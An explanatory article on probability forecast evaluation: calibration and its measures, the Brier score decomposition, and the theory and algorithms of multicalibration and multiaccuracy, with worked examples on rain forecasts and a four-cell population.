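# Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability: testing probability forecasts on many subsets of cases

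## What makes a probability forecast good, and why is calibration not enough?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance that an event will happen. Weather services issue them for rain, life insurers use them for deaths within the year, and hospital software produces them for complications such as sepsis. Statisticians have long judged forecasts by calibration, which requires, for example, that it rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. But calibrated forecasts can still give people very little information. Since 2018 computer scientists have developed stricter criteria. Multicalibration requires calibration on many overlapping subsets of cases, and outcome indistinguishability requires that no test in a chosen class can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the forecast probabilities.

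The outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the forecast $p$ is the reported probability that $y$ will be 1. The features $x$ are whatever the forecaster knows about the case beforehand, such as the humidity or a patient's age and blood pressure. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) sets out the standard model, in which each case's features and outcome are drawn together from some joint distribution. The true conditional probability $p^*(x)$ is the probability that $y$ is 1 given $x$. A forecaster who always reported $p^*(x)$ would be using all the information that the features contain about the outcome. But nobody observes $p^*(x)$, only a single outcome, 0 or 1, for each case.

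### Why nobody can check a single forecast

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain tomorrow is compatible with both rain and a dry day. This hardly matters when one can calculate the probability or estimate it from many repeated trials. In *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) give the example of getting exactly nine heads in sixteen flips of a fair coin, and contrast it with a particular politician winning the 2028 presidential election, which will take place only once. Most forecasts of practical interest are also about events that happen once. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) lists tomorrow's rain, five-year survival and four-year graduation as events that do not repeat, and no two patients have exactly the same medical history and sequence of readings.

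The natural remedy is to look at similar cases and count. But similar in what respect? Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use an old example about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people in the crowd, only 10 paid for admission. Ten of the crowd are Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three are Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if one counts him among the spectators, 10% among the scouts and about 33% among the Canadians, and the narrower class of Canadian scouts contains nobody else to count. (Read as exact head counts, the figures do settle the matter, because nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make ten payers only if Alfred is one of each. The puzzle needs them to be rough rates.)

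Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The probability of an event changes with the class it is placed in, and the data do not determine which class is correct. Philosophers usually raise the problem as an objection to the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, have their own versions of it.

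Assuming that each day has a true probability of rain does not help much either. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes two worlds in which the only feature is the date. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, rain is certain on a random set of days fixed in advance and impossible on all other days. Records of rain from the two worlds look exactly alike, so no amount of such data could show which $p^*$ is right. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that a probability is not a property of the event, because it depends on the predictor and on how one chooses to describe the event. Even if one rejects that argument, $p^*(x)$ still depends on which features are included. Adding humidity, for example, may change the true conditional probability of rain tomorrow.

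### Calibration and how to measure it

What one can check is a forecaster's record. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a paper of 1982, gave the classic statement of the criterion: of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30%, the proportion that occurs in the long run should be 30%. For a predictor that assigns the forecast $p(x)$ to a case with features $x$, calibration means that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)=v\,]=v$$

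for every value $v$ that the predictor uses. The days with a 30% forecast may differ from each other in every other respect. Dawid counted this as an advantage, because nobody then has to settle the "true" probability of rain on a given day.

Calibrated forecasts are useful for making decisions. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a person who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain. If the chance of rain is $v$, the average loss is $0.1(1-v)$ with the umbrella and $0.9v$ without it, so the umbrella is worth carrying when $v$ is at least 0.1. If the forecast is calibrated, the person can apply the same threshold to it, and no other rule based only on the forecast does better.

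Real records rarely match exactly, and the most common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_v \frac{n_v}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_v - v\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, $n_v$ the number with forecast $v$, and $\bar y_v$ the fraction of those in which the event happened. For working by hand it is easier to count days, as Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, do. For each forecast value, take the number of rainy days that the forecasts imply and subtract the number that occurred. Then add up the sizes of these gaps and divide by the number of days. Take this invented record of ten days:

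| Forecast | Days | Rainy days implied | Rainy days observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 4 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.2 |

The gaps add up to 1.4 days, so the ECE is 0.14. Most of that comes from the two days at 50%, but if those forecasts were right, rain on both days was as likely as two heads in a row. The gap in the first row could not have been zero, because four days cannot include exactly 0.8 rainy days. So on a short record, even a forecaster who reports the true probabilities will usually have some error, and could get a lower ECE by reporting different ones.

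### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares two forecasters in this climate. One forecasts 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and the other forecasts 50% every day. Both have an ECE of zero over any even number of days. Over an odd number, the second forecaster's ECE is slightly above zero and shrinks as the record grows. The first forecaster is more useful to anyone planning a picnic, but calibration does not distinguish the two.

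The second forecaster's method produces calibrated forecasts in any stable climate. Dawid noted that someone who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain is well calibrated without being a good forecaster. The same is true of a predictor that gives every patient the population's average risk. Such a forecaster needs to know only one number, which gives no information about how tomorrow differs from today.

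ECE can even rise when forecasts become more informative. If the second forecaster moves to 50.1% on odd days and 49.9% on even days, the forecasts separate the wet days from the dry ones perfectly. Each forecast has changed by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. Gopalan and Hu count this discontinuity among the main defects of ECE. People often round forecasts into buckets before computing ECE, but in examples like this the result can then change between zero and nearly one half, depending on whether the number of buckets is odd or even.

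### The Brier score

The older alternative is to score every forecast against its own outcome. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, addressed the problem at the US Weather Bureau, and the score that bears his name is, in its usual form for yes-or-no events, the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome:

$$B=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The score is an example of a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that he or she believes. To see why, suppose that the event has probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. The expected score is

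$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] &= q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2\\ &= p^2-2pq+q\\ &= (p-q)^2+q(1-q).\end{aligned}$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest only when $p=q$, so the rule is strictly proper. Many other rules are too, including the logarithmic score.

The same algebra, averaged over all cases, gives an identity that Gopalan and Hu place at the start of their survey:

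$$\mathbb{E}[(p(x)-y)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(p(x)-p^*(x))^2]+\mathbb{E}[(p^*(x)-y)^2]$$

The second term on the right is the same for every predictor. The predictor with the lower expected Brier score is therefore closer to $p^*$ in mean squared distance, even though nobody has seen $p^*$.

One can also split the score on a given record, without assuming any distribution. Put all the days with the same forecast $v$ in one bin. Within a bin, the mean squared distance from $v$ to the outcomes equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared gap between their average and $v$. Averaging over the bins, with each weighted by its number of days, gives

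$$B=K+R.$$

The calibration part $K$ is the average squared gap. It resembles ECE but squares the gaps, so the numbers differ: the ten-day record above has an ECE of 0.14 and a $K$ of 0.052. The refinement part $R$ is the average variance within the bins. It is low when the forecaster has put like days together, whatever label each bin carries. Foster and Hart, who credit the decomposition to work by Sanders and Murphy in the 1960s and 1970s, read $R$ as the measure of expertise. In the alternating weather, over an even number of days, it separates the two forecasters completely. A third one, also theirs, forecasts 75% on odd days and 25% on even days:

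| Forecasts (odd / even days) | ECE | $K$ | $R$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The third forecaster is badly calibrated but has a far better Brier score than the second. Relabelling the third forecaster's two bins as 100% and 0% would remove all of the error, but no relabelling can help the second forecaster, who has only one bin.

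Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. This is sound advice for choosing between two forecasters, but it is less useful for judging only one. The constant forecaster scores 0.25 in the alternating weather, where perfect forecasts were possible. The best possible forecaster also scores about 0.25 over a long run if a fair coin toss decides whether it rains. The score alone therefore does not show whether a forecaster missed a pattern or there was none to find.

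### Batch and sequential forecasting

Researchers study forecasts in two settings. In the batch setting, cases come independently from one fixed distribution. A learner uses a sample of past cases to choose a fixed predictor $p(x)$ for future ones. Calibration alone is easy here, since the learner can estimate the average outcome from the sample and forecast it for every case.

In the sequential setting, the forecaster sees the features $x_t$ in round $t$, announces a forecast $p_t$, and then learns the outcome $y_t$. The outcomes need not come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary who knows the whole past may choose them. If we do assume a probability law, the true conditional probability is the probability that $y_t$ is 1 given everything the forecaster knew before the round. The forecaster can no longer achieve calibration by always forecasting the average outcome, because the average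 is not known in advance. Even so, Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the outcomes are, so a good calibration record does not prove knowledge in this setting either.

### Checking more subsets

The constant forecaster fails a simple check on the odd days alone, when it always rained but the forecast was 50%. Dawid's paper already contained checks of this kind. He let a tester select any set of days, as long as the decision to include each day used only information available beforehand. He proved that if all of a forecaster's forecasts derive from one probability distribution, the forecaster must expect the average forecast and the frequency of rain to converge on any such set that grows without end.

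Multicalibration requires a predictor to pass such checks on every subset in a class chosen in advance. If the class contained every subset, down to those with a single combination of features, only $p^*$ itself would pass. Roth and colleagues point out that this does not solve the problem, because confirming from data that a predictor passes would take many observations of every possible combination, and in realistic data most combinations appear once or never. A tester can therefore use only a far shorter list of subsets, and different predictors can pass every check on it. How far checking calibration on more subsets can force forecasts toward the truth remains open.

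## What does multicalibration require?

Multicalibration began as a proposal about fairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that uses software to predict mortgage repayment, including in a community where most people are poor and unlikely to repay. Software that maximises the lender's returns may learn mainly about everyone else and give every member of this community the same low probability. If that probability is the community's average repayment rate, the forecasts are calibrated on the community, but the lender turns away members who would almost certainly have repaid. Earlier work on fairness had asked for calibration on a few large groups, such as those defined by race or gender, and the lender's forecasts can meet that requirement. They would not be calibrated on the qualified members alone,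 which anyone could check if those members' records set them apart.

### The original definition

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start from a finite population and a class $\mathcal{C}$ of subsets of it, which may overlap. For a subset $S$ and a forecast value $v$, write $S_v$ for the members of $S$ whose forecast is $v$. A predictor $p$ is $\alpha$-calibrated on $S$ if one can set aside at most a fraction $\alpha$ of $S$ so that, among the members who remain,

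$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S_v}[\,p^*(x)\,]-v\,\Bigr|\le\alpha\qquad\text{for every } v.$$

The predictor is $\alpha$-multicalibrated on $\mathcal{C}$ if it is $\alpha$-calibrated on every subset in $\mathcal{C}$. With $\alpha=0.05$, for example, we may disregard 5% of each subset. Among the other 95%, the people with a forecast of 30% must have an average true probability between 25% and 35%, and the same 5-point margin applies to every other forecast value.

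The definition allows some members of $S$ to be disregarded because a predictor can use so many different values that few members share each one. If only three members have a forecast of 37%, their outcomes give almost no information about whether 37% was right. The version of the definition that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use in their learning algorithm sorts the forecasts into intervals of width $\lambda$ and skips any interval that holds fewer than $\alpha\lambda|S|$ members of $S$. With $\alpha=\lambda=0.05$, there are 20 intervals, and the check skips those with less than 0.25% of $S$, so the skipped intervals hold less than 5% of $S$ in total.

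Small subsets cause the same difficulty as rare forecast values, since a sample of the population may contain very few of their members. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore assume that every subset in the class makes up at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population. The guarantee does not cover smaller subsets, and it uses the same tolerance $\alpha$ for every subset it covers.

The definition compares forecasts with true probabilities, which nobody observes. But on a large subset with independent outcomes, the observed frequency of the event is very likely to be close to the average true probability. The paper proves that an $\alpha$-calibrated predictor will, with high probability, also match the observed frequencies to within $2\alpha$.

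### Weighting errors by size

Much of the recent theory uses a definition with no minimum size and nothing set aside. Collina and colleagues compute the ECE on each subset, multiply it by the subset's share of the population, and take the largest result. Writing $\mathbf{1}_S(x)$ for the function that is 1 if the case is in $S$ and 0 otherwise, the multicalibration error is

$$\max_{S\in\mathcal{C}}\ \Pr[x\in S]\cdot\mathrm{ECE}_S(p)\;=\;\max_{S\in\mathcal{C}}\ \sum_v\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_S(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{p(x)=v\}\,(v-y)\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

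*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses the same quantity. The calculation includes small subsets and rare forecast values, but they contribute little to the result.

Weighting by subset size is convenient for proofs, but it weakens the guarantee for small subsets. If the multicalibration error is at most 0.01, the ECE can be as high as 0.02 on a subset that makes up half the population and 0.2 on one that makes up 5%. For a subset of 1% or less, the bound is 1 or higher, which guarantees nothing because ECE never exceeds 1. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that the unweighted average error in a small cell can be large while the size-weighted error stays small. Its experiments also report ordinary ECE and the worst ECE on any subset.

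Researchers also differ in how they combine the errors at different forecast values. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) compares three variants: the sum of absolute errors shown above, a weighted average of squared errors, and the largest error contributed by any single value. The first two go to zero together, since the squared version is never larger than the absolute one, and the absolute version is never larger than the square root of the squared one. The third can be small even for a poor predictor if it uses many values. Suppose that everyone's true probability is 0.5 and a predictor spreads its forecasts evenly and arbitrarily over 1,000 values between 0 and 1. Each value covers 0.1% of the cases, so none contributes more than 0.0005 to the error, but the contributions add up to about 0.25. The earlier definition by Hébert-Johnson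 and colleagues avoids this problem because the error it allows at each value is proportional to the number of people who receive that value, so a predictor can't pass by spreading people over more values.

### Multiaccuracy

The 2017 paper also contains a weaker requirement, which researchers now call multiaccuracy. It drops the condition on the forecast value and compares only averages. In size-weighted form, a predictor is multiaccurate on $\mathcal{C}$ if

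$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_S(x)\,(y-p(x))\bigr]\Bigr|\le\alpha\qquad\text{for every } S\in\mathcal{C}.$$

A predictor with a multicalibration error of at most $\alpha$ always satisfies this, because the signed errors at different forecast values cannot add up to more than the sum of their absolute values. The reverse is false, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose everyone in $S$ has a true probability of 0.5, and the predictor forecasts 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half. The average forecast on $S$ is exactly right, but each person's forecast is off by 0.5.

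Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, show that one further condition rules out this kind of overconfidence. Suppose that for every $S$ in the class we also have

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_S(x)\,p(x)\,(y-p(x))\bigr]=0.$$

Given $x$, the outcome $y$ averages $p^*(x)$, so the condition means that $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S\,p\,p^*]=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S\,p^2]$. If we expand a square and substitute, we get

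$$0\le\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_S\,(p^*-p)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_S\,(p^*)^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_S\,p^2\bigr].$$

On every subset, the forecasts therefore have a mean square no larger than that of the true probabilities. Since their averages also agree, the forecasts cannot have a larger variance than the true probabilities. The predictor that forecasts 0 and 1 fails because its forecasts have a mean square of 0.5, while that of the true probabilities is 0.25. Gopalan and colleagues add conditions with higher powers of $p(x)$ to get a hierarchy of requirements, with multiaccuracy at the bottom and multicalibration at the top.

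### An example with four cells

The choice of subsets in the class matters as much as the condition imposed on them. For example, suppose a population of 400 people has two yes-or-no features, A and B, with 100 people for each combination. The true probability is 0.2 for people with both features or neither, and 0.8 for people with exactly one. The table gives two predictors that omit this pattern or get it wrong.

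| A | B | People | True probability | Constant forecast | Reversed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Let the class contain everyone and the four subsets that fix one feature: A = 0, A = 1, B = 0 and B = 1. The constant predictor always forecasts 0.5, so we only have to compare 0.5 with the average true probability on each subset. Among the 200 people with A = 1, we expect 100 events, 80 from those with B = 0 and 20 from those with B = 1. The other three subsets give the same total, and among all 400 people we expect 200 events. The constant forecast is therefore perfectly multicalibrated on this class, although it differs from every person's true probability by 0.3.

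The predictor is miscalibrated on the subset "A equals B". The forecast implies 100 events among those 200 people, but we expect only 40. With this subset included, the predictor fails the original definition for any tolerance below 0.3. The size-weighted error is 0.15 because the subset is half of the population.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, independently described the same pattern in yes-or-no decisions. If a classifier accepts exactly the black men and the white women in an evenly mixed population, it accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women. The researchers also found milder violations of this kind when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

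Multiaccuracy can miss large errors in individual forecasts. The reversed forecast averages 0.5 on everyone and on each single-feature subset, so it is multiaccurate on the original class. But it is wrong by 0.6 for every person, twice the error of the constant forecast. Ordinary calibration is enough to reject it, since only about 40 of the 200 people with a forecast of 80% are expected to have the event.

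Once "A equals B" is in the class, exact multicalibration allows only one predictor. Everyone in that subset has a true probability of 0.2, so the predictor must forecast 0.2 for all of them. Everyone else has a true probability of 0.8. If the predictor gave any of them 0.2, the overall frequency among people with that forecast would exceed 0.2, so calibration on the whole population requires their forecast to be 0.8.

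### When the subsets force the truth

The example is a special case of a general fact. For any predictor $p$, let $H$ be the set of cases where the forecast is too high, $p(x)>p^*(x)$, and let $L$ be the set where it is too low. Suppose that both sets are in the class and that the size-weighted bias on each is at most $\alpha$. Because $y$ averages $p^*(x)$ given $x$, the bias on a set $S$ equals $|\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S(p-p^*)]|$. On $H$ the difference $p-p^*$ is always positive and on $L$ it is always negative, so nothing cancels, and

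$$\mathbb{E}\,|p(x)-p^*(x)|=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_H\,(p-p^*)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_L\,(p^*-p)\bigr]\le\alpha+\alpha=2\alpha.$$

The constant forecast in the four cells reaches this bound exactly. In that example, $H$ is the subset "A equals B" and $L$ is the rest, the bias on each is 0.15, and the mean distance from the truth is 0.3. The proof needs only multiaccuracy. Conversely, a predictor whose mean distance from $p^*$ is $\delta$ has a multicalibration error of at most $\delta$ on any class. Passing the check on every subset is therefore equivalent to being close to $p^*$, up to a factor of two.

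Nobody can put $H$ and $L$ on the list in advance, because that requires knowing $p^*$. The two sets also depend on the predictor, so correcting the forecasts changes them. A list certain to include them would have to contain every subset they could be.

A fixed finite class cannot do this when there are many more kinds of cases than subsets. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* points out that $k$ subsets divide the cases into at most $2^k$ cells, according to which subsets each case belongs to. Consider a predictor that forecasts the average true probability within each cell. Every subset in the class is a union of cells, and the forecast matches the average in each cell, so the predictor is perfectly multicalibrated, however much $p^*$ varies inside the cells. With ten subsets, a predictor can pass with at most 1,024 different forecasts for a population of millions. Even coarser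 forecasts may pass. In the example, the subsets A = 1 and B = 1 separate all four cells, but the constant forecast is multicalibrated on them.

Requiring calibration on more subsets does not necessarily improve a forecast. Globus-Harris and colleagues observe that constantly forecasting the overall average outcome remains approximately multicalibrated on even a very large number of randomly chosen subsets. This is because the average outcome in a large random subset is close to the overall average.

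Globus-Harris and colleagues also found the exact condition under which a multicalibrated predictor must equal the true probabilities $p^*$. They replace subsets with real-valued functions $h(x)$ and assume that rescaling any function in the class, or adding a constant to it, gives another function in the class. The condition is that in every part of the population where $p^*$ varies, some function in the class predicts the outcome with a lower squared error than the best constant. This is sufficient because, as they prove, no function in the class can have a lower squared error than the constant $v$ on the cases to which a multicalibrated predictor assigns the forecast $v$. By the condition, $p^*$ must then be constant on those cases, and calibration makes that constant $v$. They show that the condition is also necessary.

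In the four-cell example, functions of the form $a+bA+cB$ do not meet the condition. The function of this form with the lowest squared error over the whole population is the constant 0.5, which is why the constant forecast got through. If we add the product $AB$, the class contains the true probability itself,

$$p^*=0.2+0.6A+0.6B-1.2AB,$$

and multicalibration forces it.

If we know something about the shape of $p^*$, a short list of subsets can be enough to keep a multicalibrated predictor close to it. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* studies $m$ kinds of cases arranged in a row, with true probabilities that rise in steps along the row. For any forecast value $v$, the cases for which $v$ is too high form an initial stretch of the row. The paper constructs a class of subsets whose combinations approximate every such stretch, and the number of subsets grows only as a power of $\log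 m$. On this class, a predictor's mean distance from $p^*$ is at most of the order of $\log m$ times its multicalibration error. The proof relies on the probabilities rising in steps, and without some such assumption nobody knows which short list would work.

### Subsets that a computation can identify

Calibration on every subset is too much to require, even though it would force the forecasts to match the true probabilities. Besides the amount of data this would take, a critic who knows the outcomes can always find a subset on which the forecasts did badly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who, a year in advance, gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten winter days. It rains on eight of them. The mayor complains that the forecasts for the two sunny days were far too high. But nobody could have picked out those two days beforehand, and a forecaster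 who knew the true probabilities would have received the same complaint. Kearns and colleagues similarly note that a critic can accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it happened to misclassify.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the computation that decides who belongs to a subset. A class might contain every subset defined by fixing four features, or every subset that a small decision tree can pick out. Merely requiring that features define the subset would not help much, because if no two people have the same features, one can describe any set of people by listing their features. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that a learner is to blame for missing a subset if an efficient computation on the available data could have identified it, and that otherwise the subset may just have been lucky.

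The limit greatly shortens the list. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million combinations, and the number of possible sets of combinations has more than 300,000 digits. Only 77,520 of these sets can be defined by fixing the values of four features. Specifying a random subset of people takes about one bit per person. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider a more ambitious class, which contains all subsets that circuits of polynomial size can identify. Multicalibration on this class would protect every group that any efficient procedure could find.

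Protection still depends on the features. If the lender's records show only who belongs to the poor community, no computation can find the qualified members, and the best any forecaster can do is give everyone there the average repayment rate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that multicalibration does not correct injustice that has already shaped the outcomes, such as salaries lowered by past discrimination.

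### Which quantities allow multicalibration

The true conditional probabilities are calibrated on every subset, so some predictor meets the requirement for any class of subsets. The same is not true of every quantity one might predict. Suppose the outcome is a number, such as the days a patient will spend in hospital, and a predictor reports the mean, median or variance of the outcome's distribution for each patient. Calibration then means that among all patients with the report $r$, the actual mean, median or variance is $r$. In *The Scope of Multicalibration*, Noarov and Roth (2023) showed that, under mild technical conditions, the true values of a continuous quantity always pass this check exactly when the quantity is elicitable.

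A quantity is elicitable if there is a loss function whose expected value, for every distribution of outcomes, is lowest only when the report equals that quantity. Squared error elicits the mean. The calculation for the Brier score showed this for yes-or-no outcomes, where the mean is the probability of the event. Other loss functions elicit the median and the other quantiles.

The connection comes from the way in which calibration pools cases. Suppose that two kinds of patients have different distributions, $P_1$ and $P_2$, but the same value $r$ of the quantity. A calibration check puts them together, in proportions $w$ and $1-w$. If $\ell(s,P)$ is the expected loss of the report $s$ when the outcome has distribution $P$, the expected loss in the pool is

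$$w\,\ell(s,P_1)+(1-w)\,\ell(s,P_2).$$

Both terms are lowest at $s=r$, so their sum is too, and the pool also has the value $r$. If a quantity lacks this property, some mixture of two distributions with the same value has a different value. We can then construct a population with just two kinds of cases on which the true values are not calibrated. Noarov and Roth complete the equivalence with an earlier theorem by Steinwart and colleagues, which shows that under the same technical conditions every quantity with this property is elicitable.

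Variance predictions can fail calibration even when they are correct for every person. Noarov and Roth take an example from Jung and colleagues in which the outcome is certain to be 0 for one half of the population and 1 for the other half. The variance is 0 within each half, so a correct predictor reports 0 for everyone. But the variance among all the people with that report is 0.25.

Suppose that the class contains everyone, the subset "A equals B" and its complement. In the four-cell example, no variance predictor can be calibrated on all three, even with full knowledge. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $q$ is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.16 in every cell, so calibration on the last two subsets requires a report of 0.16 for each person. But the variance among all 400 people is 0.25, because half of them have probability 0.8 and half have probability 0.2.

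The solution is to predict the mean as well. Calibration then pools only people who share both predictions, which keeps the two halves of the population separate, and each half has the predicted variance of 0.16. Jung and colleagues showed that one can multicalibrate the mean and variance together in this way. Noarov and Roth extended the result, again under technical conditions, to any quantity that becomes elicitable once another elicitable quantity is fixed. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) studies such combinations using the sum of absolute errors, whereas Noarov and Roth average squared errors. An important case in finance is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. It cannot be multicalibrated alone, but it can be multicalibrated together with the quantile that marks where those outcomes begin.

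## How is a predictor made multicalibrated from data?

The true conditional probabilities are multicalibrated on any class of subsets, but a learner sees only the outcomes of a sample of cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that in the batch setting a learner can start from any predictor and reach multicalibration by correcting one error at a time:

1. Start with some predictor $p$, which may be an existing model or a forecast of 0.5 for everyone.
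2. Look for a subset $S$ in the class and a forecast value $v$ such that the average outcome in $S_v$, the members of $S$ with forecast $v$, differs from $v$ by more than the tolerance $\alpha$. Skip any $S_v$ that is too small to check.
3. Shift the forecasts of everyone in $S_v$ by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such pair is left.

If the procedure stops, the predictor passes every check, since a failed check would have led to another shift. It is less obvious that the procedure must stop, because the subsets overlap and each shift changes which cases share a forecast. A shift that corrects the forecasts for older patients, for example, may make those for women worse.

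### Why the corrections come to an end

The proof follows the mean squared distance between the forecasts and $p^*$. Suppose that $S_v$ contains a fraction $m$ of all cases, and that the average of $p^*(x)$ there exceeds the forecast by $d$, which may be negative. Only the forecasts in $S_v$ change, so the mean squared distance falls by

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{S_v}(p^*-p)^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{S_v}(p^*-p-d)^2\bigr]\\
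&\qquad=2d\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{S_v}(p^*-p)\bigr]-d^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{S_v}\bigr]\\
&\qquad=2d\cdot md-md^2=md^2.
\end{aligned}$$

A shift may move some forecasts away from the truth, but it always reduces the predictor's mean squared distance from the truth. If every forecast starts at 0.5, this distance is at most 0.25 at the start, and it can't fall below zero. So if every shift has size at least $\alpha$ and covers at least a fraction $m_0$ of the cases, there can be at most $1/(4m_0\alpha^2)$ shifts.

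With the interval width $\lambda$ and the minimum subset share $\gamma$ from the original definition, $m_0$ is $\alpha\lambda\gamma$. If $\alpha=\lambda=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the limit is 400,000 shifts, which assumes the worst case, where every shift is as small as the rules allow.

A real learner has to estimate $d$ from outcomes. If the estimate is off by $e$, the same algebra gives a gain of $m(d^2-e^2)$, so a shift still helps as long as the error is smaller than the gap $d$. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues shifts only when the gap is at least $\alpha/2$ and keeps the error to at most $\alpha/4$, so each shift achieves at least three quarters of the ideal gain.

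The finished predictor is the starting predictor followed by a list of corrections. For a new case, a computer goes through the list in order and applies each shift if the case belongs to the corresponding subset and has the relevant forecast at that point. The list contains only the shifts that were made, so a predictor can be multicalibrated on an enormous class of subsets and still be fairly small.

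The corrections also improve accuracy. The expected Brier score equals the mean squared distance from $p^*$ plus a constant, so each exact shift also lowers the score by $md^2$. This is why Collina and colleagues recommend such corrections for models that are already trained. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a related result for a final predictor that is calibrated on the sets of cases where the original model gave similar forecasts. Its mean squared distance from $p^*$ is lower than the original model's by at least the mean squared change in the forecasts, minus a small term that depends on the tolerances, so a large change in the forecasts always improves accuracy.

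### The algorithm on the four cells

In the example with features A and B, the constant forecast of 0.5 has a mean squared distance of 0.09 from the truth. On the original class, which contains everyone and the four single-feature subsets, the algorithm has nothing to correct and stops immediately. If we add the subset "A equals B", whose members all have forecast 0.5 and an average true probability of 0.2, the algorithm lowers their forecasts by 0.3. They are half the population, so the mean squared distance falls by $0.5\times0.3^2=0.045$.

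Now only the other 200 people have the forecast 0.5, and their average true probability is 0.8, so the subset containing everyone fails the check at 0.5. The algorithm raises these forecasts by 0.3, which removes the remaining 0.045 and makes every forecast correct. No subset in the class consists of exactly these 200 people, but the algorithm could single them out because the first correction had given everyone else a different forecast.

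The starting point and the order of the corrections can affect the result. For example, the algorithm could start from the reversed forecast, which swaps 0.2 and 0.8, and use the original class again. If it corrects the 0.8 forecasts first, they become 0.2, and all 400 people have the same forecast. Their average true probability is 0.5, so the next correction moves everyone to 0.5, where the algorithm stops. The distance falls from 0.36 to 0.18 and then to 0.09. Correcting both values at once would have swapped them back and produced the true probabilities.

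### Reusing the same data

A learner that reuses a sample many times can overfit to it. For multiaccuracy, the learner needs only the average outcome on each subset in the class. These subsets are fixed in advance, and a sample of order $\log|\mathcal{C}|/(\alpha^2\gamma)$ is very likely to give accurate averages for all of them. For multicalibration, the learner needs averages on cells $S_v$ that depend on its earlier corrections, which in turn depended on the sample. Its later corrections may therefore fit chance patterns in the sample that will not recur in new cases.

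Drawing fresh data for every correction would take much more data, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reuse the same data and limit how much the learner gets from it each time. The learner submits its current forecast for a cell and receives only confirmation that the forecast is close enough or, if it is not, an approximate value for the cell's average. They do this with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that no single case has much influence on the answers. Results about differential privacy then guarantee that the answers also hold for the population. Their algorithm needs a sample of order $\log|\mathcal{C}|/(\alpha^{11/2}\gamma^{3/2})$.

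### How hard it is to find a violated subset

A computer can easily check all 77,520 subsets defined by fixing the values of four out of 20 yes-or-no features. Checking every subset takes time proportional to the number of subsets, though, and a class such as all decision trees of a given size contains far too many to check this way. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a faster search is possible exactly when a well-known learning problem, weak agnostic learning, can be solved quickly.

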